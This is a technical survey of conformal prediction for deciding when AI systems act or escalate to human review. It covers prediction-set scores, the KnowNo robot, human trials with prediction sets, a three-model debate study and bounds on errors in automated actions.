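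In the earlier question, A has probability 0.56, D 0.21, F 0.12, B 0.05 and each of the other six options 0.01. With λ = 0.1, A scores 0.18, D, F and B each score 3.42, and the rest score 10. As the threshold rises, the set grows from {A} directly to {A, D, F, B}, so sets of two or three never occur on this question. This is because once the set incurs the penalty for a second candidate, including F and B adds little further penalty.

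Wang, Sun and Dobriban compared the scores at a 95% target over 100 random splits. They used a ResNet152 on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 on TissueMNIST (microscope images of kidney cells in eight classes) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. They chose λ using separate data. Each cell in the table gives the share of one-answer sets followed by the average set size. Empty sets were too rare to affect the figures.

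| Data | LAC | SOCOP | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 53%, 2.27 | 63%, 2.48 | 75%, 249 |
| TissueMNIST | 21%, 2.65 | 36%, 2.85 | 44%, 4.93 |
| MMLU | 33%, 2.43 | 41%, 2.48 | 46%, 2.63 |

SOCOP made many more cases eligible for automation, and its sets were only slightly larger than those of LAC. The coverage guarantee doesn't ensure that the additional automated answers are as accurate as the others. Consider two scores that each miss the true answer in 50 of 1,000 cases:

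| | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-answer sets | 300 | 450 |
| Wrong one-answer sets | 6 | 36 |
| Larger sets that miss the truth | 44 | 14 |
| Error among one-answer sets | 2% | 8% |
| Limit from coverage | 16.7% | 11.1% |

Both scores have 95% coverage. The second automates 50% more cases and has a lower limit, but its automated answers are wrong four times as often. This can happen because the additional cases come from sets where a second answer was still plausible. Removing that answer makes the system act on the case instead of escalating it, without any new information.

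The experiments report coverage and set sizes but not the accuracy of one-answer sets. For λ = 0, this accuracy can be calculated from the other figures. A set with all the options always contains the right answer, so all the misses are one-answer sets, and their error is about 7% on ImageNet and 11% on both TissueMNIST and MMLU. For LAC and SOCOP, only upper limits can be calculated, and on MMLU these are 15% for LAC and 12% for SOCOP. A company choosing between these scores would need to measure the error of their one-answer sets on separate labelled cases.

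### Robots that ask for help

The same rule can control a robot. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduce KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help*, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in a microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot should ask which one the person means.

KnowNo has a language model propose four possible next actions and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then uses the model's probability for each option letter to build a LAC set. If the set has one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose from the remaining actions. The person picks the correct action, or stops the robot if that action isn't there.

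If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out every action, a single-step task fails only when the set omits the correct action. Coverage of 85% therefore guarantees that the robot and person together complete at least 85% of these tasks. Ren and colleagues want this guarantee to hold for most calibration samples, not just on average, so they use the Beta distribution to choose a stricter miss rate. With 400 calibration examples and a 1% allowed chance of drawing a sample that leaves coverage below 85%, they need to calibrate with a miss rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

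Tasks with several steps need a different calibration because the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later, so the steps are not exchangeable. The method treats each whole task as one example and scores it by its weakest step:

score of a task = 1 − (lowest probability given to a correct action at any step).

If this score is at or below q̂, every correct action has a probability of at least 1 − q̂. The robot can therefore apply the same cut-off at each step without knowing the later steps, and with the chosen probability, the sets will contain the correct action at every step of the task.

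A kitchen experiment with a physical robot and the language model PaLM-2L used a target of 85%. The next table compares KnowNo with a simpler method that adds actions from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a fixed level. Ren and colleagues adjusted that level so that both methods chose correct plans equally often in simulation.

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
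|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for planning, but the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee doesn't apply separately to the actions the robot takes without asking. The robot acted without help in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from a trial without help, the error rate in those trials was 13/33, or 39%. The published totals don't show how many of the wrong plans came from those trials.

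In a task with several steps, a robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences. KnowNo chose correct plans in 76% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%. It asked for help in 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. The weakest step determines the threshold for the whole task, so one difficult step in the calibration data can lead to more questions on easy steps.

A weaker source also made the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 and tested only planning, the share of correct plans remained at 87%, but requests for help rose to 86%. GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E regardless of content, and calibration compensated by enlarging the sets.

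These 2023 results assume that the text given to the model describes the relevant objects correctly and that the person gives reliable help. Ren and colleagues note that their method approximately minimises the average number of actions in a set, not the number of times the robot asks for help. For future work, they suggest maximising the number of one-action sets, which is close to what SOCOP does.

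### Medical decisions

In medicine, the rule would let software handle clear cases and leave doctors more time for difficult ones. The results above suggest that a 90% or 95% coverage target is not enough for this. More than 10% of one-answer sets were wrong for both Qwen on the medical exam questions and the λ = 0 method on the kidney-cell images. Both tests used existing datasets rather than patients, so they don't show how hospital doctors would catch or correct the errors.

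A clinic would also need to check different groups of patients. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use Alzheimer's disease as an example, because about twice as many women as men have it. A user could set separate thresholds for women and men, or for age groups, and then count the empty and one-answer sets in each. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the earlier calculation gives an estimate of the one-answer error in each group:

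(α · patients in the group − empty sets) / one-answer sets.

The clinic can't do this calculation separately for patients with and without the disease, because it can't count empty sets by diagnosis until it knows the diagnoses. It can still get a cautious estimate by assuming there are no empty sets. If α is 0.05 for patients with the disease and 40% of them get a one-answer set, at most 12.5% of those answers wrongly rule the disease out. Estimating the 40% requires a sample of patients with known diagnoses.

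### How reliable the escalated lists are

A 95% coverage target applies to all sets together, so a person who receives a list can't assume that it contains the true answer 95% of the time. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases have one-answer sets and only 9 of those are wrong. The system can miss the true answer in 50 cases and still meet its target, so it can miss 41 more. If no sets are empty, those 41 misses would all fall among the 100 escalated lists, and 41% of the lists would lack the true answer.

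The ImageNet experiments contain a milder case. Wang, Sun and Dobriban grouped the sets by size and measured the largest difference between coverage and the 95% target in any group. For LAC with the ResNet152, this difference averaged 20 percentage points. LAC gave one answer in 53% of its sets, and at most 9.4% of those can have been wrong. The difference must therefore come from larger sets. In at least one size group, only about 75% of the sets contained the true class, although that group may have been small. With λ tuned to reduce these differences, SOCOP lowered the average to 4 points.

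Reviewers should therefore be able to choose an answer that isn't on the list. They also need to know how often lists of that size contain the correct answer, which a user can measure on separate labelled cases.

### Whether prediction sets help people

In 2023, Straitouri and colleagues proposed the opposite approach, in which experts may choose only from the prediction set. They searched for the α that would make the experts' choices most accurate. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, point out that this work used simulated experts. Straitouri and Rodriguez ran a follow-up with real people, but they compared only people who had to choose from the set with people who could ignore it, so the study couldn't show whether a set was better than no help.

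Cresswell and colleagues tested that directly in a randomised trial and registered the main comparisons in advance. They recruited 450 people online, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions: no help, the model's three most probable answers, or a conformal set built with RAPS. They matched the two kinds of sets for coverage on the calibration data, told participants how often the sets contained the right answer, and let them choose answers outside the sets.

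The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, to identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. The table gives the effects on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among participants.

| Task | Options | Average conformal set | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with three answers |
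|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers, even though the three answers contained the correct answer slightly more often in the test data. In a further trial with 50 new participants, conformal sets averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5 lowered accuracy to 56.9%. People were about equally accurate on sets of the same size in both trials, but the second trial had fewer one-answer sets.

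Conformal sets didn't consistently save time. People were clearly faster with them on the names task, but the other two tasks showed no significant difference, and on the emotion task the group without help was fastest on average. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the time spent reading and considering a list can cancel the benefit of having fewer options.

The model's sets also tended to make people less accurate than those who had no help on object classes where the model did very poorly, such as bandages and batteries. On the emotion and names tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than the people who saw its sets. For emotions, the model was right 67% of the time and the participants 59%. On tasks like these, sending a case to an untrained person could make the answer worse.

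The trial doesn't directly test the act-or-escalate rule, because participants saw sets of every size. Conformal sets helped most when they had one answer, but the rule would handle those cases automatically and send reviewers only the larger sets, where the benefit was smaller. Those cases also tended to be harder for people without help, so the average gain in the trial probably overstates how much a set would help with an escalated case. The participants were members of the general public, and Cresswell and colleagues leave open how much experts such as doctors would benefit.

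Participants also relied on the stated coverage. The conformal groups chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, where the stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%. If reviewers behave the same way and receive only escalated lists, quoting the overall coverage could make them trust those lists too much.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) reports a less consistent benefit from a large online experiment, also preregistered. The experiment compared conformal sets with showing people the model's top answer or its top few answers. On easy images, people were no more accurate with conformal sets than with the other displays, and sometimes less accurate. On images unlike the model's training data, conformal sets had some advantage, especially when they were small. These results don't contradict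 the earlier trial, which had no group that saw only the top answer. On an easy image, that answer is usually right, and extra candidates mainly give people more chances to choose a wrong one.

A list also omits how likely each candidate is, which a reviewer may need to know. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the connection between coverage and a decision maker's goals is unclear, and they compare prediction sets with calibrated probabilities as decision aids. Suppose a set contains a harmless condition and a dangerous one. A doctor might order an invasive test if the chance of the dangerous condition is 40%, but not if it is 8%. With a cut-off of 0.07, the set is the same in both cases. Showing calibrated probabilities beside the candidates would distinguish the two cases.

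## A test with three debating language models

Wang, Xie and colleagues combine several of these steps in a system they call Conformal Social Choice. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question, a linear pool merges their stated probabilities, and split conformal prediction turns the pooled probabilities into a prediction set for the act-or-escalate rule. Their test focused partly on whether the sets could catch cases in which all three models agree on a wrong answer.

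### Debate, pool and thresholds

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. In round 0, each model answered alone, reasoning step by step and then writing a probability for every option. In rounds 1, 2 and 3, each model received a summary of the previous round's responses and answered again, so one question took 12 model calls. After every round, the pool averaged the three lists of probabilities with equal weights.

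The questions came from eight domains of MMLU-Pro, ranging in size from 798 questions (psychology) to 1,351 (mathematics). A random half of each domain's questions set the thresholds and the other half tested them, which gave 4,158 test questions. Each domain had its own LAC threshold in each round, so the coverage guarantee holds within each domain.

When the software couldn't read a model's answer, it substituted an even split over the options. This happened for only 0.77% of responses, mostly DeepSeek-R1's. With ten options, an even split adds 0.033 to each option's pooled probability. In seven of the eight domains, the final-round cut-off for a 95% target was below 0.033, so a single unreadable answer put every option in the set and sent the question to a person.

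Debate made the models more accurate, mainly in the first exchange. Between round 0 and round 3, their majority-vote accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering and from 92.2% to 94.2% in mathematics. Much of this improvement may not require debate. When DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly reviewed its own answers instead, its final accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of the debate's in every domain.

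### Coverage and set size

With a 95% target, coverage ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across the eight domains and four rounds. Chance can explain most of this spread. The lowest figure came from psychology, where measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points with 399 calibration and 399 test questions. The table shows the results after the final round, including the cut-off for pooled probabilities.

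| Domain | Test questions | Coverage | Average set size | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 676 | 94.5% | 1.01 | 0.260 |
| Physics | 650 | 94.2% | 1.27 | 0.027 |
| Economics | 422 | 93.6% | 1.65 | 0.020 |
| Chemistry | 566 | 95.6% | 1.81 | 0.010 |
| Psychology | 399 | 93.5% | 2.45 | 0.017 |
| Engineering | 485 | 95.0% | 3.84 | 0.005 |
| Health | 409 | 95.6% | 4.13 | 0.008 |
| Law | 551 | 96.4% | 6.91 | 0.003 |

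The law sets are large because the models were often confidently wrong. Their majority vote was right on only 66.7% of law questions, and the threshold had to admit options with a pooled probability as low as 0.003 to include the true answer often enough. Debate shrank the sets in the first six domains of the table, most clearly in physics, where the average fell from 2.09 options to 1.27. It made little difference in law, and in health the average rose from 3.73 to 4.13.

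Each model gives its favourite option a probability of at least 0.1, which adds at least 0.033 to that option's pooled probability. Outside mathematics, the final-round cut-offs are low enough that this alone puts the option in the set, so a set can contain a single option only if all three models favour it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried weights that favour confident models. With H_i as the entropy of model i's probabilities on a question, the weights were

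w_i = exp(−H_i) / Σ_j exp(−H_j).

The coverage guarantee applies to these weights too. After the final round, they changed coverage by an average of 0.6 percentage points and set size by 0.06 options. The researchers say the weights had little to change because debate had already made the models' probabilities similar. Before the debate, the new weights enlarged the average engineering set from 4.40 options to 5.02, which fits this explanation.

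### How often the models agreed on a wrong answer

In round 0, the models disagreed on 1,963 of the test questions. By round 3, they had unanimously adopted a wrong answer on 469 of these, or 23.9%. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this "wrong consensus". Its share rose from 14.2% after round 1 to 21.1% after round 2. After round 3, it was lowest in mathematics, at 12.1%, and highest in law, at 34.8%.

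The models agreed from the start on the remaining 2,195 questions, and they finished with a unanimous wrong answer on 117 of these (5.3%). Agreement was therefore much more reliable when the models reached it independently than when they reached it by debating. In total, the models finished with a unanimous wrong answer on 586 questions and a unanimous right answer on 3,434, and were still divided on 138.

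The researchers attribute wrong consensus to social reinforcement, in which models conform to what they perceive as the majority view. The counts are consistent with that, but disputed questions are also harder, and three models can share a misconception without influencing one another. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, warn about both conformity and shared errors. They argue that models with the same biases can propagate the same error, and that these correlated errors then look like strong agreement.

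### What a reviewer would receive

A question is flagged for review when its final-round set contains several options. With a 95% coverage target, this rule flagged 480 of the 586 unanimous errors (81.9%) and 1,097 of the 3,434 correct agreements (31.9%).

For every 1,000 questions, a reviewer would receive about 380 unanimous answers, of which 115 (about 30%) would be wrong. The reviewer would also receive nearly all of the 33 questions on which the models still disagreed. The system would act on the other 590 or so and get about 25 of them wrong. Flagging lowers the error rate among the unanimous answers the system acts on from 14.6% to 4.3%. Checking the same number of unanimous answers at random would find 230 of the test's 586 wrong unanimous answers, whereas flagging finds 480.

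These totals hide large differences between domains. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Domain | Unanimous errors flagged | Correct agreements flagged | Errors among unflagged agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 of 35 | 4 of 631 | 31 of 658 (4.7%) |
| Physics | 41 of 58 | 48 of 570 | 17 of 539 (3.2%) |
| Economics | 31 of 50 | 96 of 362 | 19 of 285 (6.7%) |
| Chemistry | 52 of 63 | 93 of 494 | 11 of 412 (2.7%) |
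| Psychology | 62 of 68 | 140 of 323 | 6 of 189 (3.2%) |
| Engineering | 73 of 83 | 154 of 375 | 10 of 231 (4.3%) |
| Health | 59 of 67 | 232 of 335 | 8 of 111 (7.2%) |
| Law | 158 of 162 | 330 of 344 | 4 of 18 (22%) |

Law has the highest detection rate, 97.5%, but only because the sets flagged almost everything. Of the flagged law answers, 32.4% were wrong, compared with 32.0% of all unanimous law answers, so the flags hardly separated wrong answers from right ones. In the first version of their paper, Wang, Xie and colleagues called law a success of "calibrated refusal". Refusing was sensible when about a third of the answers were wrong, but a rule never to automate law questions would have done about as well.

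In mathematics, the method met its 95% coverage target but failed to catch 31 of the 35 unanimous errors. The majority vote was already right 94% of the time, so sets containing only one answer came close to 95% coverage, and most of these errors fell within the 5% of misses that the target allows.

An error rate of 4.3% would still be too high for the company in the first section, where a wrong action costs fifty times as much as a check. Acting on the unflagged agreements and reviewing the flagged ones would cost as much as 6,877 checks (106 wrong answers × 50 + 1,577 checks), while reviewing all 4,020 unanimous answers would cost 4,020 checks. Acting is cheaper only when the error rate is below 2%, and no domain in the table gets that low.

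### The same errors, caught by simple cut-offs

The revised paper compares the conformal sets with three simpler rules that escalate uncertain answers. One escalates whenever the highest pooled probability is below 0.95. The other two use cut-offs set from the calibration data, one on the highest pooled probability and the other on the entropy of the pooled probabilities.

| Rule | Unanimous errors flagged | Correct agreements flagged |
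|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets, 95% target | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Highest probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Highest probability, cut-off from data | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy, cut-off from data | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The conformal sets did slightly better than the two rules tuned on the same data. Compared with the fixed cut-off of 0.95, they caught about 15 more errors but also flagged about 177 more correct answers. This is worthwhile only if one wrong action is worse than about 13 checks. The fixed cut-off also needs no labelled examples, and it caught 60% of the unanimous errors in mathematics, compared with 11% for the conformal sets.

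An even cruder rule would escalate every question on which the models disagreed in round 0. Based on the published counts, it would have caught 469 of the 586 unanimous errors, again 80%, and flagged between 39% and 44% of the correct agreements. The conformal sets were more selective, but most of the warning was already available before the debate began.

Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that the simple rules catch a comparable share of errors, and that conformal prediction's distinct value is its coverage guarantee at a fixed round and the list of candidates it gives the reviewer. The list's usefulness depends on the domain. A reviewer might save time with a list of two or three options in chemistry, but lists in law average about seven.

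### Acting before the last round

The last two subsections cover a single check after round 3. The researchers also tested a system that acts as soon as a set has only one option, which saves model calls. For cases it acted on before the final round, its accuracy ranged from 90.0% in law to 96.8% in chemistry. A rule that stops as soon as all three models agree was between 67.9% and 94.9% accurate.

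The difference comes from which questions each rule answers. In law, stopping when the models agreed settled 87.7% of the questions before the final round, and 67.9% of those answers were right. The conformal rule settled only 30 of the 551 questions before the final round and got 27 right. The published advantage of 22.1 percentage points therefore comes from comparing a small selection of easier questions with most of the law questions. In mathematics, where both rules acted on about 98% of the questions, the conformal rule was 0.3 percentage points less accurate. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe the gain as a selection effect, not an improvement in reasoning.

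The accuracy of one-answer sets also depended on when they first appeared. Those from round 0 were right 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the domain. Those that first appeared in round 2 were right 62.5% to 97.1% of the time, but some of these groups were tiny. The lowest figure, for law, comes from only eight sets, of which five were right.

The early-stopping results can't be combined with the 81.9% detection rate, because a system that acts in round 0 never produces the round 3 set that might have flagged its answer. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to early stopping either, because the choice of stopping round depends on the sets themselves.

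### Why debate enlarged the sets at a 99% target

At α = 0.01, more debate led to larger sets. In law, the average set grew from 8.59 options in round 0 to 9.20 from round 1 onwards. These larger sets probably included every available option, since the threshold had reached 1.00 and coverage was 100%. The average would still be below ten because some MMLU-Pro questions have fewer than ten options.

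As described earlier, the cause is confident errors that outnumber the permitted misses. Here, debate creates those errors. As the models converge, they give the majority's answer more probability and every other option less. When the majority is wrong, the true answer's pooled probability falls towards zero and its score rises towards 1. Law had 550 calibration questions, so the threshold for a 99% target was the 546th smallest score. Five questions on which all three models gave the true answer zero probability would set that threshold at 1 and admit every option on every question. For a 95% target, 27 such questions would have the same effect.

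The models made fewer errors in mathematics, so the threshold there didn't reach 1.00 until round 3. In that round, the average set for questions the system hadn't already settled jumped to 9.76 options. By then the system had acted on 65.4% of the mathematics questions, compared with 21.1% in economics, 2.4% in health and none in law.

For this reason, the researchers recommend an α between 0.05 and 0.10, which keeps the sets small but doesn't help a user who needs very few automated errors. With a 90% target, the final-round sets flagged 325 of the 586 unanimous errors (55%), but only 3.4% of those in physics.

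### Other models and benchmarks

In a second test, Amazon's Nova Pro replaced Qwen-3 32B, and the models debated for five rounds on 2,928 test questions in engineering, law, chemistry, physics and mathematics. The sets flagged 77.4% of the 424 unanimous errors and 27.2% of the 2,421 correct agreements, close to the first group's results. Law again had the largest sets, at 6.05 options, and mathematics the smallest, at 1.00.

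Coverage was less consistent. In physics, it was below the 95% target in every round and fell from 92.6% to 90.5% over the debate. With 650 test questions and about as many for calibration, the standard deviation of coverage is about 1.2 points, so the final figure is almost four standard deviations too low. Ties between scores can't explain the shortfall. Either the split was very unlucky or the calibration and test questions weren't exchangeable.

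Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested the original three models on LogiQA, which has 8,678 logic questions, and GPQA Extended, which has 546 graduate-level science questions. Both benchmarks have four options per question, and half of each again served as calibration data.

| Benchmark | Average set size | Unanimous errors flagged | Correct agreements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, eight domains | 1.01 to 6.91 of ten | 81.9% | 31.9% |
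| LogiQA | 3.00 of four | 90.8% | 74.2% |
| GPQA Extended | 2.75 of four | 87.3% | 61.6% |

The higher detection rates on LogiQA and GPQA Extended came with much more unnecessary review. A set with three of the four options excludes only one answer, which gives a reviewer little help. The researchers acknowledge that the sets caught more errors on these benchmarks because fewer decisions were automated, not because the sets separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

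### How the claims changed

The paper first appeared in April 2026, and a shorter version followed in July at *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems*, a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the workshop abstract, Wang, Xie and colleagues reported that the sets caught 81.9% of unanimous errors and gave a single wrong answer in only 2 cases that a unanimity rule would have escalated, a ratio of 240 errors caught for each one added. This ratio leaves out the 1,097 correct answers that the sets also flagged. A system that escalated every question would have an even better ratio, because it would catch every error and add none.

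In the abstract, the researchers also said that preliminary checks on GPQA and LogiQA showed similar behaviour "without retuning". In the revised paper, they explain that they reused the procedure unchanged but gave each benchmark its own calibration data and thresholds. The result therefore isn't evidence that a company could calibrate on exam questions and deploy on its own cases.

The revision limits the coverage guarantee to a round chosen in advance and states that early stopping has only experimental support. It also adds the comparison with simple cut-offs. The first version compared the sets with majority voting and other methods that return a single answer, and argued that such methods can't flag their own errors. That is true of a vote alone, but any rule could have used the pooled probabilities.

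The revision also changed two statements about law. The first version took the large sets as evidence of "genuine ambiguity" in the questions, while the revision allows that the models may simply be uncertain. The first version also claimed that raising α to 0.10 would still flag 90.7% of the unanimous errors in law, but that number matches law's coverage at that setting, which is a different quantity. The revision instead says that raising α increases automation but reduces detection.

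A broader claim appears in *Why Consensus Is Not Correctness in Multi-Agent AI*, an undated essay about the first version on the website of Jae Oh Woo, one of the paper's authors. It says that when the system chooses to act, its probability of being wrong is bounded. The coverage guarantee gives no such bound for the law questions, where only 18 of the 551 final-round sets (3.3%) had one option. A 95% target permits enough misses that all 18 could be wrong.

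## Limiting the error of automated actions directly

A system that debates in rounds can check its prediction set after every round and act on the first set that contains only one answer. The coverage guarantee for each round doesn't carry over to the set it acts on. With four rounds and α = 0.05 in each, the chance that at least one set misses the true answer can be as high as 20%. The system might stop at a set that misses whenever there is one, so its coverage could be as low as 80%.

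The worst case is possible. Suppose each of four rounds misses on a different 5% of cases and returns a wrong one-answer set whenever it misses, while every set that contains the true answer also contains another option. Each round has 95% coverage, but the system acts on 20% of cases and is wrong on all of them. If the misses were independent, at least one round would miss on 18.5% of cases. In a real debate, the models tend to miss on the same hard questions in every round, so the loss is probably smaller, but the separate guarantees don't ensure that.

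### Restoring coverage under early stopping

The simplest repair is to divide α among the rounds, as a user can among several suppliers. With four rounds, each round is allowed a miss rate of 0.0125, and a finite threshold requires at least 79 calibration examples instead of 19. The stricter target also makes the sets more sensitive to confident errors, as the 99% target did in the debate test.

A second repair uses one threshold for all rounds. For each calibration example, the user records the true answer's highest score over the four rounds:

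M_i = max(s₁(x_i, y_i), s₂(x_i, y_i), s₃(x_i, y_i), s₄(x_i, y_i)).

The threshold q̂ is the usual conformal quantile of these maxima. By the rank argument, the new case's maximum is at or below q̂ with probability at least 1 − α. In that case, the true answer is in all four sets, including the one from the round where the system stops. KnowNo likewise scores a robot's task by its weakest step.

The drawback is that the common threshold is at least as high as the highest of the four separate thresholds at the same α, because each maximum is at least as large as the score in any single round. For example, if a true answer scores 0.93, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 over the four rounds, its maximum is 0.93, even though its score fell to 0.10 by the last round.

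*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) applies this repair to models that can stop at an intermediate layer. The method uses each candidate's highest score so far, so a candidate that has left the prediction set cannot return. The guarantee holds for any stopping rule that doesn't use the true answer. The paper also proves that the threshold exceeds the last layer's only because of calibration examples whose earlier scores are clearly higher than their final ones.

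*Active Spiking Perception* (2026), a paper on recognizing three-dimensional shapes, instead calibrates the score at the stopping time. The user fixes a stopping rule, runs it on the calibration examples and records each true answer's score at the step where the rule stops. The ordinary recipe then works on these scores. The stopping rule can't depend on the threshold that the user is still computing, so a rule such as "stop when the top probability reaches 0.95" is fine. A user who wants to stop at the first one-answer set could build the sets used for stopping with thresholds from separate data.

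These repairs restore coverage over all cases, which still limits the error among one-answer sets only loosely.

### Three targets

Limiting automated errors directly requires choosing which rate to limit:

- wrong-action rate = P(act and wrong)
- error among acted-on cases = P(wrong | act) = P(act and wrong) / P(act)
- coverage among selected cases = P(true answer in set | case selected).

Suppose one system acts on 400 of 1,000 cases and another acts on 40, and each gets 12 wrong. Both have a wrong-action rate of 1.2%, but the error rate among the cases acted on is 3% for the first system and 30% for the second. The company in the first section saves money only if this error rate is below 2%.

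The third rate is coverage within any group of cases that a rule selects. If the rule selects cases with one-answer sets, the rate is one minus the error rate among the cases the system acts on. If it selects escalated cases, the rate is how often the reviewer's list contains the true answer.

When a system acts on every case, the first two rates are equal. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a single number for this situation, the reliability level. The system answers each calibration question several times, and a person checks its most frequent answer. The reliability level is the number of these answers that are correct, divided by n + 1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on grade-school mathematics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 66.5% on MMLU. A rule that stops sampling once the ranking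 of answers is clear roughly halved the cost.

Mouzouni describes this level as a lower bound on how often the top answer is right. That is true on average over calibration samples, but a lucky sample can give a level above the true accuracy. If a person checks 50 answers and all are correct, the level is 98.0%, while the 95% lower confidence bound on accuracy is only 94.2%. A single number for the whole task also can't be used to pick out the cases on which a mediocre system is reliable enough to act.

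### Conformal risk control for wrong actions

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to losses other than a missed answer. To keep the wrong-action rate at or below a budget β, the user follows these steps.

1. Fix the source, run it on n calibration cases, and record the top probability and whether the top answer is right.
2. For each possible cut-off t, count the wrong answers with a top probability above t. Call this number W(t).
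3. Choose the lowest t for which (W(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ β.
4. Act on a new case if its top probability exceeds t, and escalate it otherwise.

If we also knew whether the new case's top answer was right, we could choose the lowest cut-off t* at which wrong actions make up at most a share β of all n + 1 cases. Since the cases are exchangeable, the new case would be one of those wrong actions with probability at most β. The extra 1 in step 3 counts the new case as a wrong action whether or not it is one, so the actual cut-off is never below t*. Raising a cut-off cannot create a wrong action, so the probability of a wrong action on the new case is still at most β.

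The reliability table in the first section shows what this target permits. It covers 1,000 questions, with 42 errors among the 300 most confident answers. A 2% limit allows 19 wrong actions per 1,000 questions. If the errors are spread evenly through the most confident group, the system acts on about 136 questions and gets 14% of them wrong. That meets the target, but the company would lose money on every group of actions like these.

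The same argument doesn't work for the error rate among cases the system acts on, because raising the cut-off can increase that rate. If a system acts on ten cases and gets one wrong, its error rate is 10%. If a higher cut-off escalates five of the correct cases, one error remains among five cases, and the rate rises to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) points out that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly in such situations. The paper's own guarantees depend on how much the risk would change if the new case were added to the calibration data. Its applications include selective image classification.

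*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead restricts the user to a finite list of cut-offs. The error can exceed the target by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration sample grows.

### Testing a cut-off on accepted answers

Selective prediction lets a model answer only when its uncertainty is low enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) adds a statistical test that limits the error among the answers the model gives. The method, CIC, has five steps, in which α is the permitted error among accepted answers and δ is the permitted chance that the error exceeds α because the calibration sample was unrepresentative.

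1. Compute an uncertainty score for each calibration answer and label the answer right or wrong.
2. Fix a list of K cut-offs before looking at these results.
3. For each cut-off t, count the accepted answers n(t) and the wrong answers among them.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error among accepted answers, allowing each bound a failure probability of δ/K.
5. Use the loosest cut-off whose bound is at or below α. If there is none, answer nothing.

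If the cases are independent, the number of wrong answers among the n(t) accepted ones has a binomial distribution, so standard bounds apply. All K bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, because their failure probabilities add up to at most δ. When they all hold, the true error of whichever cut-off the user picks is no higher than its bound, and therefore no higher than α.

Dong and Shinnou consider two bounds. The Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(K/δ) / (2n(t))) to the observed error. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which the chance of seeing no more errors than were observed is δ/K. With δ = 0.05 and a single cut-off, meeting the company's 2% limit takes at least 149 accepted answers with no errors under Clopper–Pearson, and 3,745 under Hoeffding. Using 20 cut-offs doubles both numbers. With a single cut-off, 4 errors in 400 accepted answers, an observed rate of 1%,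 give a Clopper–Pearson bound of about 2.3%, which is above the limit.

The experiments used seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. They used half of the questions for calibration and half for testing, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives results on CommonsenseQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Each cell shows the error among accepted answers, then the share of questions answered.

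| Model | Error if it answers everything | 5% target | 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4%, 66% | 9.2%, 87% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 4.3%, 66% | 9.2%, 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 4.3%, 57% | 9.2%, 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 24% | 4.0%, 18% | 9.0%, 62% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1%, 39% | 9.0%, 61% |
| Vicuna-13b | 34.7% | 5.5%, 4% | 7.1%, 13% |

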